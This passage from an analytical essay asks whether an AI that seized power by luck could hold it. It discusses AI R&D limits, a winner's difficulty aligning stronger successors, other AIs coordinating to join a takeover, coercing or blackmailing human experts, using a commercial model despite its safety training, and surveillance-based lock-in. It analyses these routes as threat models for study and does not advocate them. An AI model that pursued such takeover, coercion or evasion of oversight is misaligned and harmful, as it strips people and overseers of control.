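The companies' figures also come from work in which people cooperate with the AI. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI choose the projects, check the results and repair the equipment, and nobody is attacking their power stations. A winner under attack might have no staff, or staff who were trying to sabotage it. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing for experiments as possible bottlenecks even under peaceful conditions.

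AIs are also better at some parts of the work than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems. A winner trying to run damaged and half-understood systems would have a lot of debugging to do. In a METR test, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. Each could spend up to $10,000 on computing, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes their contributions as small. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI working alone on such problems to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit.

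Even a successful programme might improve the wrong skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in "narrow" capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A winner that could already break into computers might train a successor that was brilliant at it but still lacked the judgement to run a country. The winner would have no quick way to test whether a new model was good at keeping officials loyal.

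### The winner's own alignment problem

A winner that trains a stronger AI also has to give it the right goals. Its own developers presumably failed at this, or it wouldn't have seized power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI once AI systems can fully build their successors. A winner could lose control of its successor in the same way.

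Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons it threatens people. Suppose an AI that wants to make paper clips builds a stronger AI and gives it an exact copy of its goal. If the goal counts only the clips each AI makes itself, they become rivals for the world's steel, and the stronger one will probably win. Changing its own code might be no safer. Salib points out that an improved version with different goals would want to keep them, so it wouldn't agree to change back. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* likewise argues that an AI shouldn't make itself much more capable unless it can guarantee that its goals will survive.

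Salib argues that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version. An AI that recognises the danger before it can align the improved version will choose not to improve itself. He expects AIs at roughly human level to be in this position, so he predicts that progress would pause there if the decision were theirs.

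A lucky winner is less likely to hold back from building a successor that might not share its goals. If it won because it habitually overrates itself, it may not recognise the danger. If it is losing its hold on power, it may reasonably accept the danger. Suppose it has a 20% chance of keeping power on its own, while a successor would have an 80% chance but only a 50% chance of sharing its goals. Building the successor would give those goals a 40% chance of prevailing, twice the chance they would have without it.

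In this example, there is also a 40% chance that the successor keeps power and uses it for something else. The lucky winner would then have lost power, as the argument for collapse predicts, but people would face a much more competent ruler. People's chance of regaining control would have dropped from 80% to 20%, whichever AI's goals prevailed.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view to Salib. It argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. But being smarter helps with a goal only if the smarter AI still has that goal, which Salib doubts.

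A better reply is that the winner might not need much effort to build a successor that shares its goals. In online discussions, one commenter argues that the winner's training method has already produced those goals once, so a second AI trained the same way is fairly likely to have them too. Another thinks this works for goals that training often produces, such as gathering resources, but not for strange ones that arose by accident. The argument also fails for selfish goals, because if the winner wants rewards for itself, a successor with the same character will want them for itself, not for the winner.

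The winner might also be able to pass on its goals deliberately. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* mentions experiments on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed on some of its preferences to another through seemingly unrelated training data. This worked when both models came from the same base model, so it might help a winner that retrained a copy of itself, but perhaps not one that built a new model.

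Some improvements carry little of this risk. For example, running the same model on faster chips shouldn't change its goals. A cautious winner could make small changes and test each one, but this would be slow, and a winner with strong opponents might not have time.

### Other AI systems

The winner could seek allies among existing AIs instead of building a more capable one. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines a world in which AIs run factories, data centres, investment firms and most law enforcement. In that world, a single misbehaving AI isn't generally a problem, because the others would oppose it or alert people. But if many AIs would like to take over, each has reason to join a takeover once it expects the others to.

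Christiano compares this to a revolt or coup, and the AIs would be in much the same position as the ten garrisons in the earlier example. They could all join in after a war or another shock, or after a few AIs acted strangely enough to make others think human control was failing.

A successful decisive act would be a very strong signal of this kind. AIs that had been waiting for a good moment might join within hours, and some would have skills the winner lacked. The winner could also offer them computing power. Salib cites game theory findings suggesting that AIs may cooperate more easily than people in such situations.

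Other AIs could join in without obeying the winner, however. In Christiano's account, each AI tries to break down human control of its own part of the world and seize its own source of reward. People could therefore lose control everywhere while the winner commands little beyond its own data centre. A more capable AI would also have no obvious reason to serve a less capable one for long. If the others discovered that the winner had only been lucky, they might turn on it because they expected it to fall, as garrisons do in a failing coup.

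The winner might do better with AIs that have no ambitions of their own. If it captured a commercial model that followed instructions, it could ask for a defence plan as a customer would. The main obstacles would be that the model's safety training might make it refuse, and that the winner might not be able to tell whether the plan was any good.

### People with the skills

An AI that captured an organisation would immediately have access to the human experts who worked there. Engineers may keep a power station running on the first day because they don't know who is giving the orders. An AI that controlled payrolls, official email accounts and private records could also pay, deceive or blackmail people. Recruiting new specialists would take longer, perhaps weeks, and they would need to learn how the captured systems worked.

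AI Futures Project's scenario shows how someone might gain power by relying on AIs' skill instead of their own. The head of the leading AI company wants to make its AIs secretly loyal to him but doesn't have the expertise. Copies of an AI do the technical work, and he gets the access they need from a few compliant employees, who think they are helping him investigate spies. The AIs later build a stronger successor that is also loyal to him. The successor helps persuade the government to give rival companies' computing power to his company, and he ends up as the real power behind the US president.

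He succeeds because his helpers are extremely able and truly loyal. The scenario assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals afterwards, and that one company has a commanding lead. AI Futures Project adds that events would look the same from the outside if the AI were using the man and planned to turn on him later. A lucky AI that depended on human experts would have a similar problem, because it couldn't be sure whether they were serving it or waiting for a chance to remove it.

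It would also have trouble judging their advice. Suppose 80% of its advisers are honest and right 90% of the time, while the other 20% deliberately mislead it. An adviser picked at random gives good advice 72% of the time. Following the majority of three raises this only to 81%, and advisers who conspired could lower that figure. The Bolsheviks could find commissars who shared their beliefs to watch their former tsarist officers. An AI could use copies of itself, but a copy that doesn't understand power stations can't easily tell whether an engineer is sabotaging one.

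### Institutions in place of skill

An AI might not need much skill if it could set up institutions that kept it in power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that human-level AI would be enough, so a ruler wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

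Many of their methods seem fairly simple. The institution could store its goals in many places, with error correction so that they never changed. It could return AIs to a tested earlier version before their goals had time to drift, and have other AIs supervise them and vote on important decisions. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. It needn't do all this at once, because an institution stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to make itself stable for centuries. A lucky winner's hazard might then fall fast enough to let it keep power for a very long time.

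A lucky winner would be unlikely to meet the conditions that Finnveden and colleagues assume: an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce any number of AIs that reliably share its goals. They also say they are not discussing whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. A winner with that much dominance would have few dangerous opponents left, and producing AIs that reliably share its goals is the same alignment problem it would face with a successor.

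Surveillance on this scale would also take a long time to build. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could perhaps do as much computing as a human brain. Using one AI of that size to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year at that price, several times the output of the world economy, and in 2022 there were only enough chips for a few million such AIs. They expect computing to become far cheaper and a world with AGI to become far richer, but neither change would help a winner that might fall within six months.

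A winner that captured a working surveillance system could use it from the first day, or it could watch only the people able to do it serious harm, if it knew who they were. An automated system might miss threats its designers hadn't expected. Finnveden and colleagues are especially unsure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

Some methods of preserving an AI's goals would also make it harder for the AI to learn. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution couldn't act competently if it kept resetting all its AIs, because they would forget what they had learned. A lucky winner could avoid the danger of a disloyal successor by never building a stronger AI, but then it would be no more capable than when it took power. It would also have to stop everyone else from building one, which would require finding every hidden data centre in the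 world.
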